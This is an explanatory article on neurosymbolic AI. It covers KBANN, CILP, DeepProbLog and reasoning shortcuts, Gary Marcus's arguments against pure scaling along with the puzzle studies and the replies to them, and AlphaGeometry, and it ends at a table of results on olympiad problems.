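# Neurosymbolic AI and the case against pure scaling

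## How rules and neural networks are combined

Neurosymbolic AI is a field of research that combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network handles a set of examples well. A symbolic system, such as a logic engine or proof checker, applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. Researchers have built hybrids since at least the early 1990s. The field is now part of a wider dispute about scaling, the practice of improving neural networks by adding parameters, data and computation. Some researchers expect scaling alone to lead to general intelligence. Others, most prominently the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that reliable reasoning also needs symbolic machinery.

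Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because training can adjust many weights together, a network can learn regularities that nobody knows how to write down, such as what separates a handwritten 3 from a 5. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) lists several drawbacks of networks. They take a long time to train, they get rare cases wrong because few examples cover them, and people find them very hard to interpret once trained. Rules are easy to read and apply as surely to unfamiliar cases as to familiar ones. But a hand-built rule set usually assumes that its rules are complete and correct, which they seldom are for real subjects, and a large one can be intolerably slow. It also becomes hard to change, since altering one rule affects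 others in ways its builders cannot easily predict.

### Two designs

A neurosymbolic system can be defined as one in which a neural network and a symbolic system each do part of the work. Researchers dispute how closely the two must be connected. Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, defines the field by a cycle of translation in which one algorithm turns a symbolic system into a network and another extracts a symbolic description from a trained network. He also distinguishes two designs, which he calls integration and hybrid systems.

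Integration builds the rules into the network. The designer can use them to set the network's layout and starting weights, or can add a penalty for outputs that break a rule to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In a hybrid system, the network and the symbolic program stay separate and pass results to each other, as when a language model writes a proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. AlphaGeometry, which writes proofs for olympiad geometry problems, is a hybrid system. A separate checker lets the designer guarantee that its rules are applied on every run, however badly the network performs. Training data can change rules that have become weights, which helps mainly when the rules were faulty to begin with.

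### KBANN: rules as starting weights

KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, is an early and unusually clear example of combining rules with a neural network. Towell and Shavlik's contribution was to train the network they had built from logical rules. The translation of logic into networks goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943.

The method starts from a set of if–then rules that an expert believes are roughly right. Each known fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and each final conclusion an output unit. A condition that must hold gets a link of weight 4, and one that must not hold gets a weight of −4. The threshold is (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must hold. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in practice.

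Take the rule "A if B and C and not D". Two conditions must hold, so the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The unit for A computes

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(4B + 4C − 4D − 6))

| B | C | D | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

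Only the combination that satisfies the rule pushes the output above one half.

If either B or C alone is enough for A, a threshold of 2 works because one true condition contributes 4. But suppose one rule for A requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven were connected directly to A, any threshold low enough for the first rule would also activate A when only 1, 3 and 4 are true, which satisfies neither rule. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own hidden unit and lets A respond to either.

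At this point the network reproduces the rules, including their mistakes. So that training can correct them, KBANN adds inputs that an expert thinks relevant but the rules omit, and, if the user asks, some extra hidden units. It then links every unit to all units in the next layer up, giving any link the rules don't specify a weight of zero, and adds a tiny random number to every weight. Finally, it trains the network on labelled examples using backpropagation, the standard procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Training can strengthen a link that started near zero if the rules missed something, and can weaken a link that the rules specified.

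The network begins with confident answers, and training with the usual squared-error measure hardly changes the weights when a confident answer is wrong. This is because the correction to an output a contains the factor a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, in which this factor cancels.

### The DNA promoter experiment

They tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The data were 106 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, each 57 letters long, half of them promoters. The rules, which a colleague had drawn from the biological literature, required particular letters at particular positions. They were so strict that none of the 106 sequences satisfied them, so they classified every sequence as a non-promoter and were right only half the time.

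The procedure was to train on 105 sequences, test on the one left out, and repeat until every sequence had had its turn. The documentation of the public dataset, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1990), in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*, gives the error counts from the first KBANN paper:

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Standard neural network with one hidden layer | 8 |
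| O'Neill's method from the biological literature | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour (compares with the three most similar examples) | 13 |
| ID3 (learns a decision tree) | 19 |

KBANN made half as many errors as an ordinary network, but the sample was so small that the difference was only four sequences. The 1994 paper repeated the comparison with more competing methods and 11,660 trained networks, and KBANN again performed best.

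KBANN's advantage shrank as the amount of training data grew, which matters more for the argument about scaling. With few training examples, its error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of the ordinary network. With the largest promoter training set, the gap was about four points. On a second task, finding the boundaries at which cells cut superfluous DNA out of a gene, Towell and Shavlik had 3,190 examples and a sparser set of rules. With the most training data, the ordinary network beat KBANN by two points. They suggested that the rules may have kept the network from finding a better solution. The rules therefore acted as a substitute for data and were valuable while it was scarce.

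KBANN's accuracy on the promoter task may be due largely to the rules rather than the method. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega dropped one poorly supported condition from the rules and let each remaining pattern match with up to two wrong letters. Without any learning, the loosened rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4%. Ortega chose the limit of two by looking at all the data, so this is not a fair test of prediction. But a learner that picked only this number from 85 training examples still averaged 92.5% on sequences it had not seen. Towell and Shavlik report the same accuracy for KBANN with 80 training examples (a 7.5% error rate).

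The arithmetic of KBANN's units makes this less surprising. A pattern of six required letters gives a threshold of 5.5 × 4 = 22. If training lowers that to 14, any four of the six letters are enough. Loosening a rule that is too strict is about the easiest correction such a network can make, and the promoter rules happened to need it. Towell and Shavlik's tests on rules they had deliberately damaged fit this reading. Even adding one superfluous condition for every two already there did little harm, but reversing 30% of the conditions made KBANN perform worse than a network with no rules.

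Training moves the weights away from 4 and −4, which makes the rules harder to read from the network. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) presented a way to extract the corrected rules and found that they were nearly as accurate as the network itself. The approach did not spread far, however. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) concede that the work of that period never had the lasting impact of some other research of the time, although it repeatedly showed that combining knowledge and data could beat using either alone.

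### CILP and the "third wave"

In 1999 d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha gave this line of work a firmer theoretical base with CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), which translates a logic program into a neural network. A logic program is a list of if–then rules in which "not D" means the program cannot derive D. CILP gives each rule one hidden unit, which receives links from the rule's conditions and has a link to its conclusion. It also feeds the network's outputs back to its inputs.

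Suppose a program contains the fact E and the rules "B if E" and "A if B and not D". The first pass through the network establishes E, the second B, and the third A. No rule derives D, so further passes change nothing, and the state the network settles in is the meaning of the program. D'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha proved that the network settles in this way for a broad class of programs, including some whose rules refer back to one another, which KBANN did not accept.

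The proof depends on calculating how large the weights must be, because a fixed weight, such as KBANN's 4, can let errors build up from one unit to the next. If B and C in the worked example come from other units, their values are 0.88 instead of 1, and a false D is 0.12 instead of 0. The output for A then drops from 0.88 to 0.64, and after a few more such steps the network would no longer reach the conclusion.

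D'Avila Garcez extended the programme in two books. He wrote *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* (2002) with Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay. *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (2008), written with Luís Lamb and Gabbay, extended the translation to logics of time, knowledge and possibility. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb later presented neurosymbolic AI as the "third wave" of the field. They described the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s as well founded but inefficient and the deep networks of the 2010s as efficient but unsound, and argued that the next wave should combine the two.

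D'Avila Garcez now proposes repeating the translation cycle many times: train a network a little, extract rules from it, reason with them, put the consolidated knowledge back, and train again. In his example, a network might learn the relation "greater than" from pictures of block towers. Someone could then extract the rule that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. That rule holds for towers of any height and for numbers too.

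The approach is attractive, but it depends on extracting rules that describe the network accurately. A rule can match a network closely on the cases that have been checked and still misdescribe it on others. D'Avila Garcez himself calls extraction the main bottleneck, and for large language models (large networks trained to predict text) "a daunting task, if not impossible". The programme is therefore still some way from being a practical alternative to scaling.

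### Learning digits from their sums

KBANN's rules also could not contain variables, so a statement about any X and Y needed a separate copy for every pair of objects. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes this limit by keeping a logic program next to the network. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. DeepProbLog does not fit neatly into either of the two designs, because the program remains separate but the network trains through it.

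The standard demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, say 8, with no indication of which digits the images show. For each image the network produces ten probabilities, one per digit. The program contributes a single rule: the sum of two images is s if the first shows i, the second shows j, and i + j = s. The probability of a sum is then

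P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(i) × p₂(j), taken over all pairs of digits with i + j = s

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3, 0.2 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being an 8. For the second image it gives 0.6 to 5, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 8. Two readings add up to 8:

P(sum = 8) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

The labelled sum is 8, so training pushes its probability from 0.48 towards 1. Each extra unit of probability on "the first image is a 3" adds 0.6 to this figure, and each unit on "5" adds 0.3. A unit on "8" adds nothing, because the network gives no probability to the second image being a 0. Since the ten probabilities for the first image must add up to one, the training step moves probability towards 3 and away from both 5 and 8. DeepProbLog can do this calculation for logic programs in general because it compiles them into circuits of additions and multiplications,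 and backpropagation works through these circuits as it does through a network.

A network can learn to recognise digits from sums alone because some sums have only one solution. A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s, and a sum of 18 only from two 9s. Once the network recognises a 0, the sum of any pair that contains one gives the other digit. The network doesn't have to learn arithmetic, and a programmer can use the same network on longer numbers by adding a rule for carrying.

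### Reasoning shortcuts

In the same task, a network may satisfy the rule on every training example while attaching the wrong meaning to the symbols, so a neurosymbolic system can go wrong without any sign of it. Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso and colleagues have analysed this failure, which they call a "reasoning shortcut", since 2023.

If the training data contains every possible pair of digits, the network cannot take a shortcut. Two images of the same digit a are labelled with their sum, 2a, and a network that reads both images alike can only get 2a by reading each as a. But suppose every training pair consists of one even and one odd digit. A network could then read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Shown a 4 and a 7, it reads 5 and 6 and correctly answers 11. The same holds for every pair in the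 training set, so the loss is zero, and more data of this kind would not reveal the problem. Shown a 2 and a 4, however, the network reads 3 and 5 and answers 8 instead of 6.

This weakens one of the main selling points of such systems, that people can understand an answer by inspecting the symbols. High accuracy on the final task, even with a correct rule, does not establish that the symbols mean what their names suggest. In this example, the swapped reading is the only alternative that fits the training sums, so labels for images of a single digit, such as 0, would rule it out. Richer tasks may have many alternative readings, and ruling them out could require direct labels for the intermediate symbols, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

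### Cost and ease of use

In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with two other general-purpose tools on time and memory, but not accuracy. Scallop is similar to DeepProbLog but builds on Datalog, a simpler logic language from database research. DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints and uses an optimisation program to find outputs that respect them. The tasks were the digit sums, a toy problem about which people work in which places, a problem about properties of lists of numbers, and checking whether a picture contains a red shape above a blue circle.

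| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB | 37.7 ms, 574 MB |
| Persons and places | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB | 14.9 ms, 577 MB |
| Lists of numbers | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Shapes in pictures | 755.1 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB |

(Training time per example, and memory for training.)

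DeepProbLog is slightly faster than the other systems on the digit sums. But it takes 57 times as long as Scallop on the picture task, where the program has to consider pairs of objects along with their colours, shapes and positions. ProbLog searches for every way a conclusion could be true, and the number of ways grows quickly with the number of objects. Scallop can limit itself to the most probable ones. In the example above, keeping just one would give 0.42 instead of 0.48, a modest loss of precision that may reduce computation a lot. LEFT, which only handles questions about images, was even faster than Scallop on the picture task, at 6.2 ms.

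Sinha and colleagues found that every framework leaves a lot of work to the programmer. DeepProbLog users must convert raw data into logical queries by hand and cannot train on two queries at once. Scallop requires familiarity with Datalog. DomiKnowS has built-in components for reading data and lets users label intermediate symbols as well as the final answer, which guards against shortcuts. But on the number-list task, its users had to write out every possible query in advance. Most of these systems also require someone to write the rules. Sinha and colleagues expect large language models to take over much of that work, but a person or a program would have to check the rules because these models hallucinate.

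## Gary Marcus's argument against pure scaling

KBANN's lead over an ordinary network shrank as the training data grew. Supporters of pure scaling, the view that scaling neural networks is enough for general intelligence, expect the advantage of other hand-built rules to shrink too, because they think a big enough network will learn whatever the rules would have supplied. Marcus argues that making a network bigger will not make it apply a rule reliably to cases unlike its training examples.

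### The case for scaling

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers find it by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss L is 1.94. Using ten times as many of each takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The probability the model typically assigns to the token that actually comes next rises from 14% to 16%. This gain is small but predictable, and small drops in loss have often come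 with large gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, the formula predicts only the average loss, not which mistakes will disappear.

The historical argument for scaling comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then computation became cheaper, and general methods that could use more of it performed far better. He names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that researchers should build in only ways of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

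Sutton objects to built-in human knowledge, which is not quite an argument for pure scaling. A hybrid of a network and a general search procedure could satisfy him, and one of his own examples, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was a symbolic system. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, replies that Sutton's examples are closed-ended. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while understanding a news story can require knowledge of almost anything. The reply was stronger in 2020 than it is now, since language models have become useful on open-ended tasks largely through the methods Sutton recommends.

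### The argument in outline

Marcus has made versions of his argument since the late 1990s. It has three premises:

1. Reliable reasoning needs operations on variables, which work for any value of the variable.
2. Networks trained on examples do not learn such operations beyond the range of their training data.
3. Scaling lowers the average error without removing this failure.

He concludes that developers must build symbolic machinery into AI systems.

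A line of code such as y = x + 2 is an operation on variables. The program binds x to a number and adds 2, which works as well for a number nobody has ever typed in as it does for 3. Marcus thinks people have a similar ability from early in life. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in the pattern "la ta ta" could recognise the pattern in new syllables.

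It is hard to deny that arithmetic and formal proof need such operations, since one wrong step can ruin the result. The need is less obvious in everyday reasoning, where most rules have exceptions. Marcus accepts this and wants systems that can represent both the rules and their exceptions, such as that birds fly but penguins don't.

### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's simplest evidence that networks fail to learn general rules is a network that has to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even, so the last digit is always 0. Marcus reports results such as these:

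| Input | Correct copy | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new even numbers correctly but turns odd numbers into even ones. The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input arriving through that weight

The last input digit is 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 whatever the other digits are. The network learns to copy the first three digits, but each output unit has its own weights, so nothing it learns about those digits carries over to the fourth. Adding hidden layers does not help, because the last input still contributes nothing during training.

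The training data are also ambiguous. "Copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" both fit every example. People prefer the first rule because they assume that all the digits work alike. A designer can build the same assumption into a network by using one set of weights for every digit, as convolutional networks do for every part of an image. If the network then learns to copy the first three digits, it will copy the fourth too. Marcus notes that such results depend heavily on how the designer sets up the problem, and he praises convolution as valuable built-in structure. But convolution contains no explicit rules or symbols. The example therefore shows that a network needs suitable assumptions to generalise, but not that it needs symbolic machinery.

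### Training networks to generalise

Language is a harder test. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that a network could learn what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" meant and still fail on "jump twice" if it had only seen "jump" alone. This fitted Marcus's view. But in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that a different training method largely removed the failure.

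They trained a standard transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on a long series of small invented languages. In one of them, "lug" might mean a blue circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "lug fep" calls for three blue circles. In the next language, the words had new meanings. Each time, the network received a few examples and had to interpret a new combination. Because the meanings keep changing, the network can't rely on memorising them and has to learn to infer a word's meaning from the examples and apply it elsewhere, which is close to binding a variable to a value.

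The network was right about four times in five on a language it had not seen, roughly as often as people who took the same test. Its error rate on the "jump twice" problem fell below 1%. Yet it failed every time the correct answer was longer than any in its training. So networks without built-in symbols can learn some operations of the kind Marcus describes, but what they learn may still fail outside a certain range. Lake and Baroni also had to design the training to teach this skill, and it is an open question how far ordinary text teaches it.

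### Apple's puzzles

Many of the failures Marcus has pointed out disappeared as models were scaled up. In 2020 he quoted an output from GPT-2, an early language model, which said that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seventeen frogs on the log. Current models answer such questions easily. To support the claim that scaling leaves the underlying failure in place, researchers need a task they can make steadily harder without changing its rules.

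In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles of this kind to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
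| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

On the easiest versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight discs. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, and performance did not improve.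 This result supports Marcus's argument most, because he thinks networks are bad at carrying out a given procedure on new values.

Marcus welcomed Apple's study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but answered that people invented computers for such tasks. That is a fair standard for artificial general intelligence, but it makes the comparison somewhat one-sided, because a person with a computer can write a program and the models Apple tested could not run one.

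### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. One was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. The other was that long Tower of Hanoi solutions may not fit into a model's output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

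The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, but they pointed out that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs. Not all models of the time shared this failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

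The objection about output length is much weaker. Lawsen himself estimated that a 64,000-token limit leaves room for at least 12 discs, and he acknowledged that most models failed well before that. He suggested that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit. However, with eight discs the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and a lack of space does not explain an illegal move. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models failed at the Tower of Hanoi although none of their answers reached the token limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight discs.

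### Why accuracy drops so suddenly

Shojaee and colleagues call the drop a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. They suggest that a model may follow roughly the right procedure with slightly imprecise weights, and that the small errors add up until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

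accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

| Length of task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would fall from 98% to 6% with three more discs. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models and eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well and failed completely in one case. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the right procedure.

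Much of Marcus's argument still holds under this explanation. In the formula, the noise r must fall to a quarter of its value each time the task doubles in length, or accuracy drops. To do as well with 20 discs as with eight, a model would need about 17 million times less noise, while a ten-line program can solve both without any changes. On this account, scaling may let models handle longer tasks, but it does not remove the limit.

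A simpler remedy is to check each step. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. It asks a language model for one move at a time, repeats the question, and accepts an answer once it leads the vote by a set margin. Ordinary software counts the votes and tracks the discs, so the result supports neither pure scaling nor the view that language models can't do long, exact tasks.

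Later models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on pattern matching, but by their own formula for success over many steps, a small, constant error rate at each step would also produce a steep drop. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

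### Must developers build the symbols in?

Even if reliable reasoning needs operations on variables, a network might learn to carry them out without a developer supplying them. Marcus recognises this possibility and quotes a bet by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that deep networks can achieve something like symbolic computation in their own way. Marcus adds that a designer could unknowingly build a network that manipulates symbols, and that only a close study of its workings would reveal this. If such a network succeeded, he would count it as a victory for symbols as well as for networks.

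This makes his position on symbols hard to refute from performance alone. A successful hybrid supports it, and a successful network might turn out to contain symbolic operations. Marcus says that a successful network with no parts that correspond to such operations would count against him. The claim that developers must build in symbolic operations is easier to test, and the evidence for it is weaker. Lake and Baroni's network had no symbolic component. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on just 30 examples of an extended Blocks World solved every test problem at sizes from 6 to 23. Their designers gave the input a fixed structure, and whether such help amounts to building in symbols is a matter of degree.

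### Four steps towards robust AI

*The Next Decade in AI* sets out Marcus's alternative to pure scaling, which involves much more than adding a logic engine. It proposes four steps towards what he calls robust AI, meaning AI that applies its knowledge across different situations as reliably as an ordinary adult does.

Marcus starts with a hybrid architecture that combines learning from data with operations on variables. The system also needs large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape. It would have to learn most of this knowledge, but Marcus would build in basic frameworks for time, space and causality to make the learning easier. It also needs reasoning, to infer facts it hasn't been given. Finally, it needs cognitive models, which are internal records of a particular situation that it updates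 as things change. For example, someone who hears that a shelf holds two books, and then that a friend has added another, updates their model to a shelf with three.

His main example of the last two steps is Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what each character knew and expected at each moment. But people had to translate the plot into logic by hand, and Marcus said a system that could do this automatically would be a major step forward. Language models have since become good at turning text into formal statements, so scaling has helped with the part Cyc could not do.

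In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) make a more cautious claim than some of Marcus's headlines suggest. They call hybrids "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. They reason that reliable answers about the world require world models, which hybrids can provide, but this does not show that only hybrids can provide such models. They also cite Apple's study as evidence that language models reason unreliably, but do not discuss the replies to it.

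A separate argument, from efficiency, does not depend on any limit to what networks can learn. Alvaro Velasquez and colleagues argue in *Neurosymbolic AI as an Antithesis to Scaling Laws* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) that symbolic knowledge can let smaller models with less training data do work that would otherwise take a much larger model. KBANN's results on small datasets support this, and also suggest that the benefit will be greatest where data are scarce or computation is expensive, and may disappear elsewhere.

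### Marcus's predictions

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that the measures they tracked did not capture real comprehension. If the title was a forecast that progress would stall, it was wrong. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay, GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and in 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. The essay's complaint about reliability has held up better, since language models continued to invent facts.

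In 2020 Marcus predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without symbolic tools. Language models now use such tools routinely, and Marcus has claimed Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra as vindication, though whether they vindicate him depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. The headline of his February 2025 commentary in *Fortune* said that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). That was true at the time, but it is a much weaker claim than that deep learning had hit a wall.

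Marcus has also been willing to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecast of AGI by 2029, and Musk did not take up the offer. A later bet did find a taker in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024:

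- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
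- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense.

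The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. The Metaculus forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83% when 54 people had made forecasts. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the three tasks that call for prize-winning work, even if it does all seven others. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 improve his chances on the last task and perhaps on scientific discovery.

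The outcome of the bet will provide little evidence about pure scaling, because the terms allow any kind of AI system. If a hybrid system completed eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet, but the result would support his view of how to build AI.

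## Hybrid systems and scaled models in mathematics

Mathematics tests pure scaling more directly than Marcus's bet does, because hybrids and ordinary language models have attempted the same kinds of problem and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. But the results are easy to misread, since a symbolic program can do three different jobs in a system that proves theorems: find steps of the proof, help train the network by generating examples or scoring its attempts, and check the finished proof. If the program finds most of the steps, a success is weak evidence about what a larger network could do alone. If it only checks the finished proof, the network has done the reasoning, and the check gives readers a reason to trust the result.

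### How AlphaGeometry works

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which pairs a small language model with a deduction engine, a symbolic program that derives every conclusion its rules allow from given facts. The engine has rules about triangles, circles and parallel lines, and a routine that combines equations about angles, ratios and lengths. If it derives everything it can without reaching the goal, the language model proposes a new point or line, and the engine resumes with the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine reaches the goal or the system runs out of attempts.

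Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with the school geometry theorem that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, its angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC, fails to reach the goal, and stops.
2. The language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC from the definition of a midpoint, AB = AC from the problem, and AD = AD. Triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, so the angles ABD and ACD are equal.
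4. Because D lies on BC, these are the angles of the original triangle at B and C, which proves the theorem.

The model contributed only the midpoint. Choosing a point to add is the hard part to automate, since there are infinitely many options and the engine's rules relate only points already in the diagram. A useless point wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, because the engine derives everything that follows.

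Pappus of Alexandria proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without using a midpoint, by comparing triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. A symbolic system with a rule that allowed this comparison would not need a network to suggest the midpoint. How much a network has to contribute therefore depends on what the symbolic system can do on its own.

### Training on invented theorems

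Few geometry proofs exist in a form a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program drew random diagrams and let the engine derive everything it could about each one. For each derived fact, it then traced the proof backwards to find which parts of the diagram the proof used.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the base angles are equal. The proof uses D, but the theorem can be stated without it. The program therefore moves D from the given facts into the proof. The language model can learn from this example to add a midpoint when given a similar triangle and goal.

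The procedure yielded about 100 million different theorems, and about nine million of them needed at least one added point. The model trained on all the theorems, then again on the nine million. The engine generated the training examples, found every proof step except the added points, and guaranteed that the finished proof was correct, since each step applied one of its rules.

### Results on 30 olympiad problems

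The test set consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly competition for secondary-school students. Trinh and colleagues compared the full system with versions that replaced or removed the language model:

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written heuristics proposing points | 18 |
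| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

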